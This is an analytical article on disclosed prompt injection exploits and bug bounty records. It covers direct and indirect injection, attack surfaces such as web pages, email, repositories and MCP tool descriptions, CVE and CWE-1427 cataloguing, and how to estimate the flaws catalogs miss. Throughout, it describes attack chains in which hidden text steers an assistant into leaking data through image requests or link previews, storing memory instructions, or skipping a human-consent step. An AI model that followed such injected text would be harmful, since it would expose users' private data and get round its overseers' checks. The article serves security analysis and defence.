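# What disclosed prompt injection exploits and bug bounty records show about which surfaces are at risk

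## Prompt injection, input surfaces and the kinds of public record

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. The attacker supplies text, or sometimes an image or a sound clip, that makes the model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. A line in a stranger's email might cause an email assistant to forward private messages. The problem became more serious as companies connected models to inboxes, files, browsers and code, because a connected model takes in text from strangers and can act with the user's permissions.

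Since 2023, security researchers have published many working attacks on commercial assistants, and some vendors pay outsiders to report such flaws. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) analysed thirty-six studies and incidents dated between February 2023 and January 2026. This public record is the main evidence about which kinds of input are dangerous, but researchers picked the targets and vendors decided what to confirm, so the recorded cases may differ systematically from all the cases that exist (selection bias).

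### Why data can steer a model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. A developer building a summarising tool writes instructions, attaches the document and passes both to the model as one sequence, in which no text has the fixed status of a command.

In SQL injection, a similar weakness in older software, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries solve this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In the UK National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that the comparison misleads people, because a language model has no equivalent separation and only predicts the next token.

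Developers label the parts of a prompt to mark the operator's instructions, the user's request and the output of tools. The labels help, but models can still confuse instructions with data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models of its time and found that putting instructions in the system prompt (the operator's part) and data in the user's part did not reliably keep the two apart. Neither fine-tuning nor better prompts produced a model that was both reliable and useful. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to detect which role the model assigned to a passage. Across four model architectures, the style of the passage determined the role, and the tags around it were not a reliable boundary. A model can therefore treat text in a document as a user's request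 if it is written like one.

Researchers don't yet know whether the missing boundary can be built. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes one attempt, which wraps every instruction and piece of data in a typed block with its own identifier. The model is trained to carry out an instruction only when an explicit call names it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists typed regions as a promising direction, but warns that the labels must actually change what the model does. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and he advises developers to limit what a model can do after an injection succeeds.

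If he is right, almost any input that reaches a model is exploitable in principle. Whether an input is dangerous then depends mostly on who can write to it, what the model can do after reading it, and how often attackers target it.

### Direct and indirect injection

Brodt and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection by the attacker's relationship to the victim. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something to make the application misbehave. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker has placed instructions in content that the application reads, such as an email or a web page. One poisoned page can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it.

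The direct form came first. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits the report to Jon Cefalu. The public learned of the flaw in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence but followed the instructions in it instead. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack on 12 September, by analogy with SQL injection. He hoped for a version of parameterised queries for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. Goodside's posts came four months after Preamble's report, which shows that a flaw can be published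 well after it is discovered.

Greshake, Endres and four co-authors introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. The paper tested it in three settings, and the strength of the results varied a good deal. Most of the dramatic results came from mock applications that the researchers had built on OpenAI's models, with prepared content and no access to real systems. In these tests, an email assistant forwarded the malicious message to the user's contacts, an injection persisted in the assistant's stored notes, and a model fetched new instructions from a simulated attacker's server. Injection was also possible against GitHub Copilot, a commercial code-completion tool, but it was fragile and worked much less well inside larger programs.

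The third target was Bing Chat, a deployed Microsoft product. The Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar and, with the user's permission, let it read the open page. The researchers put instructions in the hidden comments of local web pages, so that the public would not encounter them, and played the victim themselves. In one session, the chatbot got the user's name through small talk and then urged him to follow a link that contained it. The injected text told the model to persuade him without raising suspicion but did not specify how. A public demonstration page by Greshake hid its instructions in text of font size zero. The visitor did not have to ask about the page, only to chat while it was open.

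Greshake told Vice that the team gained access to Bing Chat only after releasing the preprint, so the preprint came slightly before the paper's first attack on a real product. The demonstration took place no later than 1 March 2023, when Willison (2023) linked to it in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*.

An attack on ChatGPT from the following month does not fit neatly into either category. Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, describes how Roman Samoilenko built a web page that added instructions to any text a visitor copied from it. The visitor then pasted the instructions into ChatGPT along with the text. The attack looks direct if classified by route of entry, but it is indirect by the criterion of Brodt and colleagues because the user is the victim. The latter seems the better reading for understanding risk to users.

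### The parts of an attack

An invented example shows the separate parts of an attack. A purchasing manager receives a proposal from a supplier and asks her company's AI assistant to summarise it. The last page contains instructions in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to look up the price her firm pays a rival supplier and add it to the web address of an image. The assistant searches her mailbox, finds the price and writes a normal summary with a tiny image at the end. Her screen loads the image from a server that the supplier controls, and the server receives the price as part of the web address. The supplier uses the price to decide how much to charge in the next negotiation, and her firm pays more than it would have.

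The injection surface, the kind of input that carried the attacker's text to the model, was a shared document. The model's actions were searching the mailbox and writing the image address. The exfiltration channel, the route the data left by, was the image request, and the harm was the worse contract. Security researchers call the whole sequence an exploit chain.

Each part can change independently. The supplier could have put the same instructions in a calendar invitation. If the assistant had refused to load images from unknown servers, the hidden text would still have steered the model, but the price would not have leaked that way. Without access to the mailbox, the assistant would not have had the price.

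Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, describes an attack in which text on a web page caused Bing Chat to send out data through an image request. Microsoft fixed it in June 2023. As far as Rehberger could tell, at least part of the fix was a rule that let images load only from a few trusted domains. That rule restricts where image requests can send data, but it does not stop text on a web page from steering the model, so a reader who records the case as "web pages, fixed" would draw the wrong conclusion about the surface.

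### The main surfaces

The catalogue by Brodt and colleagues includes at least one case for each surface below. The products in brackets are example targets.

- Web pages: text, often invisible to a human visitor, on a page that the assistant opens or finds by search (Bing Chat, ChatGPT).
- Email: a message from anyone who knows the address (Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of the 2025 flaw EchoLeak).
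- Calendars: the wording of an invitation (Google Assistant).
- Shared documents: a file that someone uploads or shares (Notion AI, Google Gemini Enterprise).
- Chat: a message in a workplace channel (Slack AI).
- Forms and tickets: a sales enquiry or a bug report (Salesforce Agentforce, the code editor Cursor).
- Repositories: code, comments and discussion threads in a software project (GitHub Copilot).
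- Tool descriptions: text that an outside tool supplies about itself to an agent, often through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common standard for connecting tools (MCP-based agents).
- Link parameters: text inside a web address, which reaches the assistant when the victim opens the link (Microsoft Copilot).

Some of these surfaces are easier to reach than others. Anyone can send an email or fill in an enquiry form, but posting in a company's chat normally requires an account there. The categories also overlap. An issue on GitHub is both a ticket and part of a repository, and the attack on Gemini Enterprise could enter through a document, calendar or email. Any count of exploits per surface therefore depends on how one classifies such cases.

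### What each kind of record can establish

Most of what the public knows comes from blog posts or papers in which a researcher explains an attack they found and shows it working. Nearly all of these are proofs of concept, meaning demonstrations with no unwilling victim. A good write-up establishes that the full attack chain worked at least once, on one product, at one time. It rarely gives a success rate, and nobody else can repeat the test after a fix. Some write-ups have no vendor confirmation, which leaves the finder as the only source, though detailed evidence can still make them convincing. For example, PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* describes a flaw that the security firm reported on 1 December 2025 and published after HuggingFace's security team did not respond.

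A vendor advisory is a vendor's notice of a flaw in its own product, usually listing the affected versions and the fix. It is good evidence that the flaw existed, because the vendor can inspect the system and gains little by inventing a defect, but it often omits how the attack worked. When a vendor states that it knows of no exploitation, the reliability of that statement depends on the vendor's logs.

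Some flaws also receive a CVE entry, a public identifier for one software vulnerability. An authorised body, often the vendor, assigns it. CVE-2025-53773 identifies a flaw through which injected text could make GitHub Copilot run an attacker's code. Entries often carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under CVSS, a standard formula that rates the properties of the flaw, not the number of attacks. Many prompt injection flaws never get a CVE number, so a missing entry means little. The penetration tester Joshua Wright complains of this gap in TechTarget's *Prompt injection attacks*.

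Bounty payments come from vulnerability reward programs, in which a vendor pays outsiders for reports within a stated scope. A payment shows that the vendor thought the report worth money under its own rules. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* describes a 2023 finding that Google accepted 22 minutes after submission and paid for within three weeks, while rating the issue high in impact but low in likelihood. According to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*, Rehberger told OpenAI in April 2023 about a similar flaw that let ChatGPT leak data through images, and the company's decision was "won't fix". Microsoft and Anthropic addressed the problems he had reported to them. OpenAI began to mitigate the flaw in December 2023, so its earlier refusal was evidence about company policy, not about whether the attack worked.

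Incident reports describe attacks on targets that did not consent, which security people call in-the-wild exploitation. The reports vary greatly in quality. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* covers a Twitter bot, run by the recruitment site Remoteli.io, that users hijacked in September 2022. The entry names the system, gives a date and draws on four separate reports, and the bot's absurd replies were public. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, by contrast, a technical director at the security company Check Point describes attackers who got an AI agent to stop logging their activity by writing instructions into web request headers. The attack is plausible, but outsiders can't check the account because it names no victim and gives no date or technical trace.

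Attack telemetry consists of counts from scans or traffic logs. It can show that injected instructions are present at scale, which no single write-up can do, but what a percentage means depends on its denominator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports a finding by the vendor Ox Security that prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's description) appeared in 22% of flagged MCP servers. That figure covers only servers already under suspicion, and it doesn't include a count of victims.

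### Exploitable, attacked, harmful

People often conflate three questions about prompt injection: whether an attacker can exploit a given surface, whether anyone has done so against an unwilling target, and how often an attack causes harm.

A single sound proof of concept shows that one product was exploitable on one date. Failed attempts cannot prove that a product is safe, because another wording may succeed. Evidence of real attacks has to come from incident reports or telemetry, and it can be thin even when a surface is plainly exploitable. Memory poisoning, in which injected text is stored in an assistant's long-term memory and affects later conversations, is a current example. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that it is still mainly researchers who demonstrate it and that attackers do not yet use it broadly.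 By contrast, many people attacked the Remoteli.io bot in practice, but they did hardly any damage beyond embarrassment.

The frequency of harm is the hardest to establish because it requires counting both attempts and losses. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, came closer than most. They found 12,075 injected instructions in a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses, then ran controlled trials in which models summarised pages containing such instructions. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. Even these figures do not give a rate of harm. Many of the instructions came from site owners trying to detect or deter AI crawlers, and a model that complies with a request for random numbers does little harm.

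## Public catalogs and what they leave out

Public catalogs that include prompt injection flaws have very different totals. One round-up of the second quarter of 2026 has six cases, a list of software vulnerabilities has 29, a keyword search returned 905 results, and an index of AI security incidents has more than 7,000 entries. The catalogs count different things, and a finding reaches them only if several people decide to pass it on.

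### From a finding to an entry

CVE-2026-96893 made it from discovery to a public catalog entry. Mert Coskuner, who works for the code-hosting company GitLab, found that a logged-in user could sometimes put crafted content into an AI agent's instructions, which might make it run commands in another user's name. GitLab reserved a CVE number on 23 September 2026, released fixed versions and published the record on 13 October. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists it under the Common Weakness Enumeration category *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The flaw was easy to catalog because the finder worked for the vendor, which could assign its own CVE number.

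An outside researcher depends on other people at each step. The vendor may never answer, as with PromptArmor's report to HuggingFace, or may decline to act, as OpenAI at first did over the image leak in ChatGPT. The researcher can still publish without the vendor's confirmation. Even if the vendor fixes the flaw, someone must still decide that it deserves a CVE number.

The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to decide which flaws get CVE numbers and to publish the records. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the CNA whose declared scope best fits the product gets the first opportunity to assign a number. That CNA is often the product's supplier, which then decides first whether a flaw in its own product enters the catalog.

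A researcher can request a CVE number elsewhere, but most routes still go through the vendor. According to *CVE Numbering Authority*, the vulnerability database VulDB accepts submissions from anyone but first contacts the CNA responsible for the product. Red Hat, a CNA of last resort, likewise refers the researcher to the appropriate CNA or tries to notify it. According to HackerOne's *cve requests*, the company running the bounty program requests the number, and only if it has opted in to the feature. A researcher can therefore collect a bounty for a flaw that never gets a number. However, under the rules, a CNA loses its right of first refusal if the only way to request a number from it comes with terms that restrict assignment or publication.

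The CNA must also judge whether the finding is a vulnerability at all. The CVE Program's definition requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. However, CNAs should not normally count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect" detection as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. If a product screens incoming text for injected instructions, its vendor could argue that this rule covers a new wording that gets past the screen. If the injection leaks private mail, the researcher could reply that the leak is the vulnerability, regardless of the screen. Both readings are defensible, so one company can accept a finding as a vulnerability while another rejects a similar one.

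### Flaws that only the vendor can fix

A CVE number is most useful when someone outside the vendor has to act. An administrator who reads that GitLab 19.3 versions before 19.3.5 are vulnerable can check her server and upgrade it. When Microsoft fixed the image leak in Bing Chat, users had nothing to install, because Microsoft runs the service.

The CVE rules do not exempt such services. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, a security company's article on the 2024 revision, quotes a rule that CNAs must not decide whether to assign a CVE number based solely on the type of technology, with cloud and artificial intelligence given as examples. But CNAs kept considerable discretion. The rules recommend assigning a number and publishing a record when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when someone other than the CNA has to act or assess the risk. A vendor that has already fixed its own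 servers can conclude that neither condition holds.

The ten records that CIRCL's list shows in full fit this explanation. All ten name specific versions of software that customers or developers install, such as a project-management tool and Amazon's toolkit for building agents. None concerns ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, although researchers have published attacks on all three. Ten recent records are too few to show how often flaws in hosted services get numbers. Still, ranking products by these records would make obscure open-source agents look riskier than the best-known assistants.

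Flaws can also get their CVE numbers late. The security company VulnCheck assigned four of the ten, and the delay between public disclosure and the CVE record ranged from five days for the agent LangAlpha to 84 days for the agent Vibe-Trading. A count for one quarter will therefore miss flaws that were disclosed in that quarter but got their numbers in the next.

### The weakness class CWE-1427

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws into types. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, so a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) publishing a record in 2023 could not have used it.

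On 17 November 2026, CIRCL's list linked 29 vulnerabilities to CWE-1427. The number may be low partly because Common Weakness Enumeration advises that a different class may fit when the core problem is a prompt built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted. It gives indirect prompt injection as an example. A CNA that follows this advice will file many of the attacks that matter most to users under another class. Practice varies. VulnCheck used CWE-1427 for two flaws with "Indirect Prompt Injection" in their titles, while VulDB gave a flaw in an agent called DeepSeek-Reasonix both CWE-1427 and a class for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

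Some of the 29 records probably don't belong in a count of attacks on users. One concerns a Johnson Controls installer that allows search order hijacking, in which a program loads an attacker's file because it looks in the wrong place first. Language models appear only in the name of the record's class, so someone probably picked the wrong class from a list. In another, logged-in users of a monitoring product could get its chat assistant to reveal its hidden system prompt, which is direct prompt injection with no third-party victim.

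The records also include an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, of whether exploitation is known. Of the ten, CISA noted a proof of concept for four and no exploitation for the other six. It noted no active attacks. CISA made these assessments within eight days of publication, so they are weak evidence of what attackers did later.

### What the other catalogs count

Keyword searches overcount vulnerabilities. Vulners, a search engine that combines many security feeds, returned 905 matches on 19 June 2026. The twenty most recent covered six distinct vulnerabilities. Two flaws in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, accounted for eight of the twenty results because four feeds each listed both. The other results included five research papers and reports, a news story about ChatGPT and the same Microsoft blog post twice. The proportion may differ further down the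 list, but the 905 matches are not 905 separate vulnerabilities.

In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched 100 GitHub projects that provide MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to an AI agent. They found 25 GitHub advisories, which are notices that maintainers publish about their own projects. These overlapped with the US National Vulnerability Database. They also found 147 issues (public discussion threads) that mentioned security. By reviewing these manually, they identified 18 more valid vulnerabilities that people had described in public but the database search had not found.

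MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, labels each of its case studies as an incident or an exercise, which separates real attacks from demonstrations. PromptRiskDB, an independent index of the collection, includes a case numbered 42, so ATLAS probably has at least a few dozen. But the case studies cover AI security in general, not just prompt injection. One is a 2019 exercise by Brown University researchers against GPT-2, three years before the term "prompt injection" existed.

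The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near harm, so it will usually exclude a proof of concept. It also counts by event, with all the hijackings of the Remoteli.io bot listed as one entry.

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common web security flaws, publishes a regular round-up of AI incidents. The edition for the second quarter of 2025 drew on online sources and direct reports, and included prompt injection alongside a deepfake voice scam, a data breach at DeepSeek and Sony Music's takedown of deepfake songs (OWASP, 2025). The first edition of 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April. The next presents six selected cases and starts on 1 April, so adding up the cases in both editions could count some twice.

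According to an unconfirmed figure, only one of eight major AI incidents in early 2026 received a CVE number. OWASP's summaries of its round-ups do not contain this tally. Even if the figure were right, it would be hard to interpret, because editors choose the major incidents and some of them, such as a deepfake scam, involve no software flaw that could get a number.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, the index with more than 7,000 entries, is at the other extreme. It covers publicly disclosed AI security incidents of all kinds, down to a severity level called "Info". The total shows how much material is public, but not how much of it concerns prompt injection.

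### Two MCP datasets from nearly the same search

Two research teams have tried to build a cleaner list for one part of the field. Shi and colleagues combined their GitHub findings with a database search, while He, Patel and Wang used only CVE records in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Both teams searched for disclosures up to February 2026 and started with almost the same number of records.

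| | Shi and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Database | National Vulnerability Database | CVE database, from January 2025 |
| Search terms | "MCP" | "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" |
| Records returned | 116 | 119 |
| Records kept | 35 | 24 |
| Added from GitHub issues | 18 | 0 |
| Final dataset | 53 flaws in 45 servers | 11 flaws in servers, 8 in clients, 5 in development kits |

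Most of the discarded records had nothing to do with AI. He et al. first removed duplicates and inactive entries, which left 108. Of these, 72 used "MCP" in another sense, since the abbreviation also occurs in chip packaging, Linux drivers and healthcare. The team then dropped eight records that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed. Two reviewers checked a sample of 30 exclusions. The paper reports that both found all 30 appropriate, which doesn't quite fit with the 96.7% agreement it also reports.

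The counts for servers are harder to reconcile. Shi and colleagues found 35 flaws in open-source servers through the database alone, while He and colleagues found 11 in servers of any kind, about a third as many from nearly the same source data. The period covered can't explain much of the gap, because the protocol only appeared at the end of 2024. One possible reason is that He and colleagues required the description itself to mention MCP in an AI context, which could exclude tersely worded records.

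Dates in the smaller dataset can also mislead. Fourteen of the 24 flaws are dated January 2025 because many records gave only a year and the software filled in 1 January, as He and colleagues point out. Someone who plotted the data without reading the paper would see a surge that may never have happened.

Neither dataset is a count of prompt injections. In their dataset, He and colleagues classify seven of the flaws as command injection, five as path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) and four as remote code execution. They treat prompt injection as a separate problem. In the dataset of Shi and colleagues, 81% of the flaws are "taint-style", which means that untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation without adequate checks. Their main example is Markdownify, a server with a tool that converts web pages to plain text. The tool checked little more than that the web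 address was not empty, so an attacker who could steer the model could make the tool fetch pages from the server's private network. Web developers have known about this kind of bug for years, and the only new part is that a language model passes on the malicious address.

### Conventional flaws behind an injection

Anthropic's mcp-server-git, which lets a model work with the version-control program Git, shows why such cases are hard to classify. He and colleagues list three critical flaws in it, CVE-2025-68143, CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145, and describe the last two in detail. In CVE-2025-68145, the server checked paths badly, so a request could reach other repositories even when an operator had restricted the server to one. In CVE-2025-68144, the server passed arguments to Git without checking them. He and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed both in version 2025.12.17.

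Both defects were missing checks in ordinary code. An attacker who controlled the client program could exploit them without a language model, and prompt injection was another way to get bad arguments to the server. Anthropic's repair reduced what an attacker could gain but did not stop a malicious file from steering the model. The two defects should therefore be included in a count of flaws that an injection can reach, but not in a count of defects that cause prompt injection.

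Secondary descriptions of these flaws can mislead. A paper by He and colleagues labels CVE-2025-68144 as command injection caused by unsanitised shell execution. But in the mechanism it describes, an attacker adds an extra option to a Git command, which is usually called argument injection. An extra option changes what Git does, such as where it writes its output. The paper's sample attack runs a different program, which would normally also require a shell to interpret the text. The difference affects how much damage an attacker could do, so a researcher classifying this case should rely on Anthropic's advisory.

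CNAs do not file such flaws consistently either. Amazon's agent toolkit has a tool that asks a human for consent before running Python code. In CVE-2026-78379, a crafted prompt could send the request through a second tool with a setting that skipped the consent step. Like the Git flaws, this was a missing check in ordinary code that a prompt could reach, but Amazon filed it under CWE-1427. A flaw in Lavish, an editor for AI-generated web documents, is filed under four classes. Its local server did not authenticate requests, so a website the user visited could read local files and queue prompts for the agent.

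The rules for counting vulnerabilities distort totals further. Under these rules, CNAs should consider whether problems can be fixed independently. An attack that uses three separately fixable bugs can therefore produce three CVE numbers, while an equally harmful attack on a hosted assistant may produce none. Catalogs would be easier to compare if each entry recorded the underlying defect and the attacker's route to it in separate fields.

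### Estimating what two catalogs missed

If two catalogs cover the same kind of flaw, their overlap gives a rough idea of how many flaws both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count wild animals from two rounds of trapping. The formula is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of flaws in the two catalogs, m is the number that appear in both, and N is the estimated total.

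Suppose that catalog A lists 60 flaws, catalog B lists 40, and 12 are in both (all invented numbers). Catalog A lists 12 of B's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it also lists 30% of all flaws, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. The two catalogs together list 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different flaws, so about 112 are in neither.

This works only if a flaw's presence in one catalog does not make it more likely to be in the other, and catalogs that copy each other break that condition. Suppose B's editors import 20 more entries from A. B now has 60 flaws and the overlap is 32, so the estimate falls to 60 × 60 / 32, or about 113. The estimated number of missing flaws has dropped from 112 to about 25, even though the true total is the same and nobody has discovered a new flaw. If B imports everything in A, it has 88 entries with an overlap of 60, and the formula gives exactly 88, which would suggest that no flaws are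 missing.

Real catalogs copy a great deal from one another. On Vulners, for example, four feeds carry the same Theia flaws. The two MCP datasets could not be paired for this estimate either, because both teams relied on CVE records. Even without copying, the editors of both catalogs are likely to notice a flaw in a well-known product, which also raises the overlap and lowers the estimate.

Other errors push the estimate up. The European vulnerability database gives the Theia flaws its own numbers, so an analyst who matched entries by number alone would miss the overlap. Catalogs that cover different things also share few entries. If A and B had only four flaws in common because one took only software bugs and the other mostly took incidents, the formula would still give 600.

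Adjusting for copying cannot account for flaws that had no chance of entering either catalog. If a vendor fixes a flaw in its own server and neither the vendor nor the finder publishes anything, the flaw is not counted in n1, n2 or m.

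## Which surfaces the disclosed exploits used

Brodt and colleagues list their 36 studies and incidents in a table that gives the date, target and route of initial access for each. Initial access is the step in which the attacker's text enters the model's context, so the column records injection surfaces, which vulnerability catalogs do not. Web pages are the most common surface with eight cases, followed by code repositories and their issue threads with five. The size of the lead depends on how one assigns rows to surfaces, because five rows name several surfaces and a sixth names none in particular.

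### Counting the 36 cases

The routes are short free-text descriptions, such as "Untrusted repo content" and "Doc/Cal/Email". Counting them requires some rules:

- A case belongs to the surface where the attacker put the text, whatever the model took it for.
- Only the first entry counts. Instructions that the model fetches later do not.
- A disguise or an encoding is not a surface.
- A GitHub issue counts as repository content, while a ticket in other work-tracking software has its own row.
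- A case that names surfaces from more than one row goes under "several surfaces", and one that names no surface goes under "unspecified".

The first rule matters when a product reads one surface through another. Lasso Security's IdentityMesh attack on Perplexity's Comet browser used text in a GitHub issue, which a browser opens like any other web page. For this reason, *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, lists where the attacker plants the text separately from how the agent perceives it. Counting by how the agent perceives the text would probably move IdentityMesh from repositories to web pages.

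The second rule applies to cases such as ChatGPT ZombAI, an attack that Rehberger published in October 2024. A web page caused ChatGPT to store instructions in its long-term memory, and those instructions made it fetch new commands from GitHub issues that Rehberger controlled. The attack entered through the web page, although it also relied heavily on GitHub. The third rule covers ArtPrompt, which disguises forbidden requests as pictures made of keyboard characters. It counts as a direct prompt because the attacker types these pictures into the chat.

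| Surface | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 | Total | Added: February to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Repository or issue | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Direct prompt | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Email | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Document or skill file | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Link parameter or fragment | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Image | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Workplace chat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
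| Form | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Calendar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ticket | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tool server | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unspecified | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Several surfaces | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 | 1 |

A skill file, in the fifth row, is a set of instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a task. The link row covers two mechanisms. Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot, used the part of a web address that fills in the user's question. HashJack, an attack on AI browsers, used the part after the # sign, which normally tells a browser where on the page to scroll.

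The last column comes from four web searches, which looked for OWASP's 2026 round-up, its tracker of agent incidents, and the 2026 publications of Embrace The Red and PromptArmor. To qualify, a case had to date from February to November 2026 and involve a deployed product whose model followed an attacker's text, and only one did. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* describes PromptArmor's finding that an injected assistant can post a link containing private data in a chat. The messaging app then fetches the link to build a preview, which sends the data to the attacker. The injection could come from any "untrusted data source", so the case shows how the data gets out but doesn't identify a particular surface where the injection gets in.

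A second candidate failed the test. In August, Willison (2026) discussed an attack involving Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and tagged it as prompt injection. Three days later he accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website. He now calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings cause the exploit.

The four searches make up a convenience sample and did not cover the ten months one by one. They can easily miss a flaw, as GitLab's CVE-2026-96893, published in October, turned up only in a vulnerability list. The single case is therefore not enough to tell whether disclosures slowed after January 2026.

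### Recoding the mixed cases

Five cases involve surfaces from more than one row. Prompt Infection, a study of injections that spread between AI agents, used web pages, PDFs and emails. CurXecute reached the code editor Cursor through Slack or GitHub messages. An attack on GitHub Copilot could start from code, an issue or a web page. An attack on Google Gemini Enterprise could start from a document, calendar entry or email, and ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT, could start from an email or a file.

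The unspecified case is Rehberger's attack on the coding agent Devin, where Brodt and colleagues describe the source only as "untrusted content". *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same attack in more detail. Instructions on one web page got Devin to start a local web server that exposed its files, then visit a second page. Instructions on the second page got it to open that server to the internet and leak the address. Devin could come across these pages while doing web research or investigating a GitHub issue, but the instructions were on the web pages themselves, so the case can move to the web page row.

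One way to place the other five cases is to assign each to the first surface that Brodt and colleagues name, which keeps the total at 36. Another is to count every surface they name, which raises the total to 43. Both columns on the right also count the Devin case as a web page.

| Surface | Mixed cases kept apart | First surface named | Every surface named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 8 | 10 | 11 |
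| Repository or issue | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Direct prompt | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Email | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Document or skill file | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Link parameter or fragment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Workplace chat | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Calendar | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Image, form, ticket, tool server (total) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Several or unspecified | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 36 | 43 |

Web pages and repositories are the top two surfaces under all three methods, but the order below them is less stable. Including the mixed cases raises email from three cases to six, which puts it ahead of direct prompts, and raises documents from two to five. Emails and files mostly appear in mixed cases, so leaving those cases out would underestimate both.

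Counting every surface listed may include some that the researcher never tested. A row such as "Code/issue/webpage" could mean that the researcher tested all three routes, or tested one and noted that the others should work too. Counting only the first surface named avoids double counting, but the result then depends on the order of the list.

The ranking depends even more on how broad the categories are than on how mixed cases are counted. Emails, documents, calendars, workplace chat, forms and tickets all carry material that arrives in the course of office work. Treated as one surface, they account for nine of the single-surface cases. The Gemini Enterprise and ZombieAgent attacks, which used only these channels, bring the total to eleven. Web pages, with nine cases including Devin, then no longer rank first. A company deciding which senders its assistant should trust might prefer the broad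 category, while an engineer who has to filter calendar entries needs the narrow one.

### How the surfaces changed

The number of cases grew from three in 2023 to twelve in 2024 and 21 in the final period. The periods are similar in length (eleven, twelve and thirteen months), so the growth is not explained by longer periods. The surfaces also became more varied. The 2023 cases used only web pages and an image. Email, workplace chat and direct prompts appeared in 2024, and most of the other rows have no case before 2025.

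Product launches account for much of this, because an attacker can't use a surface until some product reads it. Bing Chat could read web pages by early 2023, and the image case followed once OpenAI had enabled GPT-4 to process images. Rehberger attacked Claude Computer Use, which lets Anthropic's model operate a computer, in October 2024, the month it came out. PromptArmor demonstrated its attack on Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork within days of the launch in January 2026. Researchers also follow company news. PromptArmor examined the email service Superhuman and related products after Grammarly bought Superhuman and another company, Coda (*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*).

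New permissions had a similar effect on older products. GitHub Copilot existed throughout the period, but the injections that Greshake and colleagues tried on its code completion in 2023 were fragile. Brodt and colleagues say coding assistants later drew interest because they could run code and access credentials. All five repository cases date from 2025, and four of them targeted coding assistants.

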